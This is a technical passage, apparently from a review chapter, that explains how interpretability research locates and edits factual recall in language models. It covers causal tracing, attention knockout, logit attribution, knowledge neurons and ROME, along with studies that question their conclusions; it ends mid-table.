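Random noise conveniently destroys information about the subject, but it produces embeddings that the model never encountered in training. Meng and colleagues found that noise with a third of the usual standard deviation did too little damage to measure indirect effects clearly. Other noise distributions gave usable but weaker effects. The early site remained when the researchers also corrupted the token after the subject.

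They did not try replacing the subject with a different one. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with this alternative in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, for example by changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL.

Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the subject with noise, but the peak nearly disappeared when they replaced the subject with another one. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. This difference does not mean that the noise results are false, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim it does. On some arithmetic tasks in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak.

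They suspect that noise disrupts mechanisms unrelated to the missing information. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 Small and prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". On normal prompts, the heads that copy the answer put 58% of their attention on the correct name. When a replacement prompt swapped the roles of the two names, these heads worked the same way but attended to the other name. After noise, they attended to both names almost equally, with 26% on one and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide them fully recovered the model's preference for "Mary" after replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

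The two corruptions also remove different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum still leaves the model with a city landmark to look up, while noise also removes the information that the subject is a landmark. Restoring a state after noise may therefore recover both the kind of thing the subject is and its particular city, and a high peak doesn't distinguish the two. Replacement tests more narrowly for the particular city, but the restored state also has to overcome a confident wrong answer, "Rome".

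Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the subject with another of the same number of tokens, rather than adding noise, whenever a suitable one exists. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda reported that researchers had largely moved away from noise, partly because the model can still recover the answer if the noise is slightly too weak.

### Probability or logit difference

The choice of measurement changes which positions look important. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda also used the logit difference, for example between "Paris" and "Rome". For each measure, they added up the effects of restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token and divided this by the sum for the tokens in the middle of the subject:

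| | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is corrupted with noise and the effect is measured in probability, as in the original study, the last subject token matters 1.74 times as much as the middle ones. If the effect is measured in logit difference instead, the last token matters less than the middle ones. The claim that recall happens specifically at the last subject token therefore depends partly on the metric.

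The softmax helps explain this. Suppose "Seattle" and "Paris" were the only possible answers. Raising the logit difference from −4 to −2 raises the probability of "Seattle" from 2% to 12%, but raising it from −2 to 0 raises the probability from 12% to 50%. The same gain in logits adds nearly four times as much probability in the second case. As a result, a state scores high on probability if it restores most of the answer by itself, and low if it only begins to restore it.

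Probability also can't fall below zero. If corruption has already reduced the correct answer to 3%, a component that works against that answer can lower its probability by at most three percentage points, so its effect is easy to overlook. Zhang and Nanda missed one such head for this reason but found it with logit difference, which they recommend. One drawback of logit difference is that the result depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks.

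### One layer or ten

Restoring several layers at once makes peaks higher. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a window of MLP layers together with restoring the same layers one by one and adding up the effects. With noise and probability, as in the original study, the joint peak was higher by these factors:

| Layers in the window | Joint peak divided by peak of the sums |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
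| 10 | 1.59 |

Restoring one layer at a time gave only a weak peak, around layer 15. Restoring several layers together usually gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects, regardless of the measure or corruption used. Since the excess appeared with more than one measure, the softmax can't be its only cause.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons. Several layers may together perform a computation that none can do alone, as in the "and" case above, or a window of restored layers may block corrupted information that would otherwise re-enter between them. Only the first would be a finding about recall, since the second would be a side effect of the method. The comparison doesn't distinguish between them, so Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only when the individual effects are too small to see.

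### Correct answers that are not recalled facts

A model can answer correctly without having learned the fact. Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", it might predict "Sweden" because it learned where she was born, or it might guess because the name sounds Swedish. Some traces in the original study's appendix already looked like such guesses. When the model predicted where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame", not the end of her name. When it predicted a person's musical instrument, it seemed to guess the piano mainly from the word "performing" in the prompt.

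Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly in CounterFact, the dataset used in the original experiments. They judged that 510 answers probably relied on shortcuts such as the sound of a name, and that the model was unlikely to have memorised 365 of the facts because their subjects were too obscure. They estimated obscurity from Wikipedia page views, an indirect measure of how often a fact appears in the training text.

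They then built separate datasets for four kinds of prediction in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models:

- In exact recall, the answer is correct and stable across paraphrases, the subject is well known, and the researchers find no shortcut that would explain the answer.
- In heuristic recall, the subject is an invented person, so the model can't have memorised the answer, but it gives the same answer across paraphrases.
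- In guesswork, the answer is of the right kind, such as a city, but changes with the wording.
- In generic language modelling, the prompt is a Wikipedia sentence whose next word is not a fact.

Causal tracing gave different maps for these groups. The middle MLP layers were important for exact recall, as the hypothesis predicts, but late MLP layers at the last token of the prompt were critical for guesswork and heuristics. The original average over 1,000 prompts had probably mixed different mechanisms, and the pattern for facts that the model most likely memorised supports Meng and colleagues' hypothesis better than that average does. For GPT-2 XL, though, the exact-recall set contains only 191 different facts, rephrased into 1,322 prompts.

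The middle MLP layers were also important for the generic sentences, even though the next word in those sentences was not a fact. The generic sentences also begin with a subject, so these layers may process names in general, with factual recall as one use of the result. A large effect from restoring these layers therefore isn't enough by itself to show that the model is looking up a fact there.

### From a bright spot to a storage site

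A bright spot shows only that restoring that state recovered part of the answer for these prompts, this kind of corruption and this measurement. Summaries of the result often claim more. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, credits causal tracing with pinpointing specific MLP blocks as the "primary site" where a model stores and retrieves facts. But the strongest MLP effects came from restoring ten blocks at a time, and no experiment on activations can show which weights store a fact.

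Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, question whether locating something in an MLP layer shows that it is factual knowledge. Instead of causal tracing, they used gradients to score neurons in BERT, an older model. They traced the choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those" to two neurons, much as earlier researchers had traced facts to a handful. They argue that MLP layers store patterns of word use, and that the division of work between MLP layers and attention is less regular than Meng and colleagues proposed. They also note that the gradient method had placed facts in the upper layers, whereas causal tracing places them in the middle. Both the models and the methods differed, so this disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong.

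Two studies from 2026 repeated causal tracing on masked diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models and again found an early site at the last subject token, carried mainly by MLP layers, and a late site where attention dominates. Attention in these models runs in both directions, so positions before the last token of a name can also take in the whole name. The last token's importance is therefore more informative than in GPT-2 XL, where no earlier position has access to the full name. The study reports effects as a share of the lost probability so that models can be compared, but warns that sharper maps may only reflect greater confidence in the answers.

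*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) replaces the subject with the mask token used throughout training instead of adding noise. This largely addresses the concern that corruption pushes the model into unfamiliar states. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the study still locates the lookup in early MLP layers, and finds that attention in the first layer assembles the state those MLPs take as input. A map of MLP effects alone would reveal little about this attention step.

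The heat map for GPT-2 XL has a similar gap between its two bright regions, and only attention heads can carry information across it. Restoring attention outputs at the final token restores everything the heads have collected from all positions at once, so the map can't show which positions they read or what information they get from each.

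## How a fact travels to the answer: blocked attention and split outputs

Attention knockout fills part of this gap. A researcher stops the last token of a prompt from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a band of layers, leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer falls. In the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", blocking attention from "of" to the landmark's name removes every direct route between them in those layers. If "Seattle" becomes much less likely, the model was using at least one of those routes.

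Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used this method on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Based on the results and several other tests, they proposed that recall has three steps. Early MLP layers enrich the state at the last subject token with information about the subject, the relation reaches the last token of the prompt, and later attention heads extract the requested attribute from the enriched state.

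### Cutting the routes to the last token

To block attention from position r to position c, the researchers set the score between them to minus infinity in every head of a layer:

score(r, c) = −∞, so A(r, c) = 0

Suppose a head at "of" gives scores of 2 to "Needle", 1 to "city" and 0 to "of" itself. The softmax turns these into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Blocking "Needle" raises the other two weights to 73% and 27%, because the weights must still sum to 100%. A knockout therefore removes one source of information and amplifies the others.

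Geva and colleagues used about 1,200 prompts per model, all answered correctly by that model. They blocked attention in nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, since information blocked in one layer could otherwise cross in the next. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation arrived before information about the subject, even when the subject came first in the prompt.

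They also blocked attention to all the subject's tokens except one. The prediction usually survived if "of" could still attend to the last subject token; otherwise it typically lost 50–100% of its probability. This agrees with causal tracing's finding of an early site, and adds that the last token of the prompt reads directly from that site.

Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to the subject. GPT-style models depend heavily on attention to the first token of a prompt, whatever that token is, and many of the prompts begin with the subject. When the researchers left attention to the first token intact, the largest drop fell from 60% to 40%, although both peaks remained. The knockout can also understate how much the subject matters. If an earlier layer has already copied something about the Space Needle to "located", the last token can still get it from there.

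Geva and colleagues took their prompts from CounterFact. Saynova and colleagues later found that many of GPT-2 XL's correct answers on that dataset probably rely on shortcuts, so the averages Geva and colleagues report probably mix recall with guessing.

### Enriching the subject and extracting the attribute

The knockouts show which layers the subject's information moves in, but not what that information is. To examine it, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the state at the last subject token and looked at the 50 highest-ranked words. For Iron Man, at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". To score these lists automatically, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and counted every uncommon word in them as a possible attribute, about 1,150 per subject. The share of the top 50 words in this set rose through the layers to almost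 50%.

Little of this was present at the start. The average of a subject's token embeddings scored 4.1%, and even the best single token scored only 19.3% on average. The researchers then set either the MLP or the attention outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. Removing early MLP outputs reduced the score at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

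This is good evidence that the early MLP layers are needed for enrichment, but the score is a loose measure of factual knowledge. The top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so a state can score well by representing just the right general topic. Zeroing ten MLP layers may also do damage beyond removing facts.

For the extraction step, Geva and colleagues projected each attention layer's output at the last token onto the vocabulary. They counted an extraction event whenever the top word was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, 68.2% of prompts had such an event in at least one attention layer, compared with 31.3% in at least one MLP layer. The figures for GPT-J were 76.7% and 41%. Extraction in GPT-2 XL depended on both parts of the prompt:

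| Attention from the last token | Prompts with an extraction event |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 68.2% |
| Only to the last subject token and itself | 44.4% |
| Subject tokens blocked | 30.2% |
| Other tokens blocked | 31.5% |

The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so the heads did more than pass on that state's top word. Some of the jump in rank could still come from translating the state into coordinates that the logit lens can read.

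Extraction also depended on the subject's enriched state. When the researchers made later attention layers read the subject's state from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to half. Doing the same for the other words had less effect, which suggests that the relation needs little processing before it moves to the last token.

Some attention heads appear to supply facts from their own weights. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among the ten strongest outputs of a head's expanded OV matrix for one of the subject's tokens. For example, one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL links "iPod" to "Apple". In that model, such links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper layers.

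### Splitting a head's output by source

An extraction event requires a layer's output to rank the answer first, so the count misses every component that raises the answer without putting it on top. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked at these smaller contributions using direct logit attribution. They split each head's share of the logit further, by the position it came from. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so its contribution to the logit of word w from position j is:

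share(w, j) = A(last, j) × u_w · W_OV x_j

Here u_w is the unembedding vector of w, and the formula treats the final normalisation as a constant. Summing the shares separately over the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens shows which part of the prompt the head used.

They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They called a head a subject head if its average contribution to the answer from the subject's tokens was more than ten times that from the relation's tokens, and a relation head if the reverse held. They called the rest mixed heads.

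| Component | Source | What it promotes in the Colosseum prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "The Colosseum" | Facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome" |
| Relation heads | "is in the country of" | Many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain" |
| Mixed heads | Both | "Italy" especially, along with other countries |
| MLP layers at the last token | The last token's own state | Many countries, without favouring "Italy" |

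Subject heads promoted the same attributes whatever the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promoted "basketball". Relation heads promoted cities when the prompt asked for a capital, and although they favored some cities over others, those preferences hardly changed with the subject. Patching the most important relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which supports the claim that they carry no information about the subject.

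"Italy" can therefore get the highest score because it is the only word whose score both kinds of evidence raise. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this additive mechanism with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 6 but −0.5 for 4 and 9, so neither part could solve the task alone. By their definition, recall is additive if several components independently raise the correct answer's score, their outputs differ in kind, and those outputs reinforce each other on that answer.

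The contributions are only partly independent, however. Some subject heads attend more or less to the subject depending on the relation. Mixed heads often favour the correct answer even when reading from the relation's tokens, because information about the subject has already spread to those tokens. An attention knockout can miss this kind of indirect route.

The additive account also offers another explanation for the extraction experiment. Geva and colleagues describe the last token as using the relation to query the subject for the right attribute. In an additive model, blocking the relation would also stop the answer from ranking first, because the answer would lose half its support. The fall from 68.2% to 31.5% fits both explanations. The heads that promote "basketball" when the prompt asks about a country support the additive account, at least in part.

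Chughtai and colleagues used a small handwritten dataset and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. Their attribution method measures only a component's direct contribution to the logits, so it leaves out the early MLP layers' processing of the subject. They found similar mechanisms in brief tests of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, but preliminary results suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

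They also suggest a partial explanation for the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". The mechanism they found enriches the state at A, and attention heads then extract B from it. Strengthening this mechanism does not strengthen the separate one that would start from B. They call this evidence indirect and suggestive.

### An attempt to take the lookup apart

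Earlier work had not explained how the early MLP layers turn a name into facts. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this neuron by neuron in Pythia-2.8B, using the names of 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. Names suit this purpose because "Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to many people, so the model has to combine the two words before it can look up the sport.

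The team at Google DeepMind began by reducing the model to the parts the task requires. For a two-token name, the first two attention layers bring the first name to the surname's position. MLP layers 2 to 6 (counting from 0) then process the sum of the two embeddings, and a linear classifier can read the sport from the result. This network of five MLP layers was 86% accurate on a filtered set of athletes.

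To test whether certain neurons detect a full name and write the sport directly, the researchers compared each neuron's response to "Michael Jordan" with its responses to names such as "Keith Jordan" and "Michael Smith". The neurons that wrote the sport were already receiving a signal specific to the full name, so earlier neurons must have done some of the work of combining the first and last names. Cutting the connections between the layers also disrupted recall, which rules out the idea that the layers all do the same job in parallel.

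Another hypothesis was that the first layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, nearly orthogonal to the codes for other names, and later layers look up the sport for each code. If the codes were arbitrary, a linear probe should do no better than chance on new names until the lookup began. Instead, its accuracy rose throughout layers 2 to 4. This ruled out the strict version of the hypothesis, but the researchers could neither confirm nor refute a weaker version in which the layers do some encoding and some lookup.

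The researchers largely gave up on explaining the lookup at this level after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work. They suspect there may be little more to find. Learning that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help a model learn that George Brett plays baseball, so training is unlikely to create meaningful intermediate steps. They recommend treating the early MLP layers as a table that gives each multi-token name its own embedding, and studying how later layers use that embedding.

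The failure is only moderate evidence for this view. The five layers have about 10,000 neurons each, far more than 1,500 facts could constrain, and the researchers say they cannot rule out an interpretable mechanism.

### GPT, LLaMA and Qwen

All of this work used GPT-style models. In September 2025, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly answered prompts for each. The DeepSeek models were Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek had trained further on the outputs of its R1 model. The study ran three tests at the last subject token.

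The restoration test used causal tracing with noise. In most GPT and LLaMA models, the largest effects came from early MLP layers. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, early attention layers also had large effects.

For the severing test, the researchers restored a clean state but kept the attention or MLP outputs at their corrupted values, much as Meng and colleagues had done. They then repeated this for the layers where each component's effects were most concentrated. The restored effect fell by:

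| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure the Qwen model looks like the LLaMA model, with MLP layers contributing most to recall. The study attributes the disagreement to severing, because information can flow around a severed attention layer. Its third test therefore set the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero and counted how many of the top 50 words were related to the subject. The count adapts the attribute score of Geva and colleagues, but also accepts words close in meaning to one in the Wikipedia set. Zeroing early MLP layers greatly reduced the count in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, while zeroing early attention layers did so in the Qwen models.

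The study concludes that Qwen models recall facts mainly through early attention. Its results better support a weaker claim, that early attention matters more in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. The MLP layers still play a large role in the severing test, and zeroing early attention could lower the score merely because the model can no longer combine the tokens of a name. The researchers partly addressed the second problem by repeating the restoration test on 100 single-token subjects, which don't need to be combined, and found that early attention remained important in Qwen.

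The results also don't divide cleanly by model family. Early attention mattered for GPT-2 Large in the restoration test and for LLaMA-3.2-3B in the zeroing test, and one Qwen-based DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

The researchers then looked for a design choice that could explain the difference:

| Model | MLP width | Attention heads | Attention type | Vocabulary | Main site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
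| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 1,200 | Multi-head | 50,257 | Early MLP |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8,192 | 512 | Grouped-query | 128,256 | Early MLP |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 1,024 | Grouped-query | 128,256 | Early MLP |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8,960 | 336 | Grouped-query | 151,936 | Early attention |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 13,824 | 1,920 | Grouped-query | 152,064 | Early attention |

Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values, can't account for the difference because both LLaMA and Qwen use it. The Qwen models' MLP widths lie between those of the two LLaMA models, and one Qwen model has the fewest heads in the table while another has the most. The Qwen models have the largest vocabularies, but LLaMA's are nearly as large, and its results resemble GPT-2 XL's. The study suggests that several design choices may interact with how each model was trained, but it did not test this.

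### Recall without attention heads

Mamba is a language model with no attention heads or MLP layers. It carries information forward in a running state that it updates at each token. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) studied a version with 2.8 billion parameters in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*. In patching experiments on 400 facts with replacement subjects, they again found an early site at the last subject token and a late site at the end of the prompt.

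Mamba has no separate connection between two tokens that a researcher can cut, so Sharma and colleagues replaced what a token passes on with an average, which blocks its information from reaching any later token. Blocking the relation's words in early and middle layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 50%. Blocking the subject also reduced it, both in the first layers, where the model assembles the name, and in layers 43–48. The order of these effects resembles the one in GPT-2 XL, but this cruder intervention can't show that the last token gets information directly from the subject.

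They speculate that any model that reads from left to right will concentrate recall at the end of the subject, because that is the first point where it has the full name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* later found that recall is concentrated at the same position in models that read in both directions, so reading order can't be the whole explanation.

### Routes and storage

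If blocking attention from "of" to "Needle" removes the answer "Seattle", then that route carried information necessary for the answer. The information could be the city itself, or only the identity of the landmark, which the head's own weights then map to the city. The link from "iPod" to "Apple" in a head's OV matrix shows how a head could do this mapping. Zeroing the early MLP layers is similarly ambiguous. Those layers may store the attributes, or they may extract what the subject's embeddings already contain, as in the construction by Ravfogel and colleagues.

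Small effects are also hard to interpret, because other components can compensate for a blocked one. Each prompt requires only one fact, so a model may use different routes when it has to combine two.

The idea of storage is open to interpretation. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, points out that the same matrix multiplication can be read as each output combining many inputs to detect a pattern, or as each input retrieving a stored row of associations, such as "basketball" and "Chicago Bulls" for Michael Jordan. Both readings describe identical arithmetic, so the arithmetic can't show which one fits.

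Beckmann proposes distinguishing them by how far a single input dominates output k, where w_ik is the weight from input i:

ratio = max_i |w_ik| / Σ_i |w_ik|

Weights of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a ratio of 0.9, which suggests retrieval, while three equal weights give 0.33, which suggests combination. The inputs and outputs would have to be interpretable features, not single neurons. Beckmann proposes the ratio but reports no measurements of it in a trained model.

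## Changing weights as a test of where facts are stored

Causal tracing and attention knockout change what a model computes during one run but leave its weights alone. To test where a model stores a fact, researchers can change some of the weights and check whether the fact changes too. Suppose someone alters one matrix in GPT-2 XL, and the model then places the Space Needle in Paris however the prompt is worded, while still giving the right cities for other landmarks. Meng and colleagues argued that an edit that works across wordings and leaves other facts intact would demonstrate a detailed understanding of how the model stores facts. But such an edit is evidence that the matrix held the fact only if the same edit would have failed elsewhere in the model.

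### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues proposed that a handful of MLP neurons hold each fact. Niu and colleagues, who repeated the method, give the score it assigns to a neuron:

α = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(γw̄)/∂w dγ

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, and P(γw̄) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has a fraction γ of that activation. The method raises the activation from zero to w̄ and adds up the resulting changes in the answer's probability. If nothing else changes, the total is the probability lost by zeroing the neuron.

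Niu and colleagues kept neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum on at least 70% of the prompts for a fact. They adjusted the 70% threshold in steps of five percentage points until two to five neurons remained, so the small number of neurons is partly a result of the procedure.

Dai and colleagues found that setting these neurons to zero made the correct answer less likely and had little effect on other words. Inserting a new answer was much harder. Their method adds a scaled copy of the new answer's embedding to the neurons' rows in the second MLP matrix. Yao and colleagues (2023), cited by Niu and colleagues, found that such edits succeeded in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

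### Writing one association into a matrix

Meng and colleagues edited the whole second matrix of an MLP layer, W, instead of a few neurons. They treated W as a linear associative memory, which returns a stored value when multiplied by the matching key. The key is the vector of all the layer's neuron activations, and the value is the layer's output.

Suppose the columns of K are the keys already in memory and the columns of V are their values. The matrix that minimises the error ‖WK − V‖ satisfies:

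W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The edited matrix W' should keep this error as small as possible while returning exactly v for a new key k. The constraint adds one term, with an unknown vector L:

W' K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + L kᵀ

Writing C for K Kᵀ, subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives:

W' = W + L (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The requirement W'k = v then determines L:

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ k)

The change to W is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Meng and colleagues call the method Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME.

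As an example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, with k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then L = (−1, 1), and W' has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1):

| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit does not change the output for the key orthogonal to k, but it unintentionally changes the output for the key that overlaps with k.

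The matrix C reduces such damage for common keys. Suppose the memory contains (0.6, 0.8) nine times and each of the other two keys once. The same edit then moves the output for (0.6, 0.8) only to about (0.51, 0.89), but it moves the output for the rarer key (0, 1) to about (0.64, 0.36). Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text, so their edits mainly protect keys that are common in that text.

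To choose k for the Space Needle, they ran the model on 50 short random beginnings, each followed by the name, and averaged the neuron activations at the name's last token. To choose v, they searched for an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's normal output at that token. The search also penalised changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", to preserve the landmark's other properties. They changed the weights only after finding both vectors.

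### Efficacy, paraphrase and specificity

They tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts to insert. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the original prompt. The paraphrase score applies the same test to reworded prompts. The specificity score uses similar subjects for which the old answer is true, and counts how often it remains more probable than the new one. For GPT-2 XL, the results were:

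| Editing method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also generated free text saying that he invented the first vaccine. Fifteen volunteers judged text from the ROME-edited model to be more consistent with the inserted facts than text from the model edited with limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

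Meng and colleagues then tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, and paraphrase scores peaked at layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found its largest effects. They took this match as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store the facts.

MEMIT, a later method by the same group, inserts many facts at once. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, when MEMIT inserts a single fact, it differs from ROME only in spreading the update over several layers.

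### Tracing effects and editing success, fact by fact

The tracing and editing results matched on average, but they may not match for individual facts. Suppose layer 6 were the best place to edit every fact, and tracing effects also peaked there on average. The averages would agree even if some facts had tracing effects that peaked at layer 18 and were just as easy to edit at layer 6 as the others.

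*Does Localization Inform Editing?* therefore compared the two for individual facts. The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly and edited each one separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the lost probability causal tracing restored, using windows of five MLP layers. They measured editing success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

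Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. If the edit raises p from 1% to 90%, the score is 0.89/0.99, or about 0.90.

The choice of which layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's rewrite scores. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the layer raised the total only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), though in most layers the correlation was close to zero.

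These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing results to explain. But the result was similar for paraphrase scores, where the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points.

The researchers also tested 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, in case most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of the fact. Tracing still added only 0.2 points. Their main finding also held for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

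They then changed the editing task to make it more like causal tracing. For each version, they tried ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one layer or five adjacent layers. The example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the last column gives the largest share of variance that tracing added for any of the four methods:

| Task | Aim of the edit | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
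| Error injection | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Promote the answer the model gives when noise corrupts the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when noise corrupts the subject | 3.2 points |

The erasure result is perhaps the most surprising, because a fact's location should matter most when trying to delete it. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy prompt and the same target as tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

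The researchers conclude that causal tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where the model's internal states carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights best alters the answer. A successful edit therefore adds no evidence for a location found by tracing, and a poor match between the two methods does not make the tracing result wrong.

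They also think tracing was useful because it revealed the role of early and middle MLP outputs at the last subject token. ROME does work better on average at that token than at others, but this comparison again relies on averages, and they note that a fact-by-fact analysis would be stronger evidence. They studied only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Reversed statements, synonyms and grammar

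An edit can pass the CounterFact tests and still change much less than a person would expect. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL output "Rome" as the capital of Canada. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but its output still gave Rome as the capital of Italy. After another edit, the model's output was a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain".

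They tested this more widely in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. The edits succeeded on the original statements in 96–100% of cases, but much less often on reversed or synonymous ones. They also cite Yao and colleagues, who tested whether edits carry over to related questions. For example, an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard should also change the city where he studied from Dublin to Boston. Edits succeeded on about 50% of such questions, compared with 90% of paraphrases.

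The failure on reversed statements is weak evidence that the edit was made in the wrong place. It resembles the reversal curse, and Meng and colleagues had already noted that changing both directions takes two edits. The synonym failure occurs because ROME computes the key from the words of the subject. If "toothache" and "tooth pain" produce sufficiently different neuron activations, an update for one barely affects the other. Both failures suggest that ROME changes the model's response to a particular name rather than a general belief about what that name refers to.

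Niu and colleagues also applied the methods to grammar. In BERT, zeroing the neuron they had linked to "these" and "those" made other plural words such as "several" less likely too. It also reduced the probability of "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but often appears with plural nouns. Across their tests of determiner-noun agreement, zeroing the selected neurons changed which word BERT preferred in at most 5.2% of cases.

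They had no more success editing a grammatical rule with ROME. After they changed "are" to "is" in a sentence about "the authors", the model used "is" with "the authors" in other sentences but kept "are" with "the pilots". The results show that these methods do not single out facts. This is weaker than their claim that MLP layers store only patterns of word use, since the same layers could store both facts and patterns of grammar.

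### Damage to related facts

The overlapping key in the example above shows how one edit can disturb other associations. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, using a two-layer transformer trained on 2,048 invented entities. They arranged the entities in three different circles and trained the model to recall each entity's neighbours up to four steps away in either direction. The model recalled 94–99% of these facts, and its internal states for the entities also formed rings.

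The researchers then used ROME to replace single facts with false ones. In the table below, distance is the number of steps between the old and new answers on the edited circle. The accuracy figures are for a different circle, which ROME had instructions to preserve:

| Distance | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
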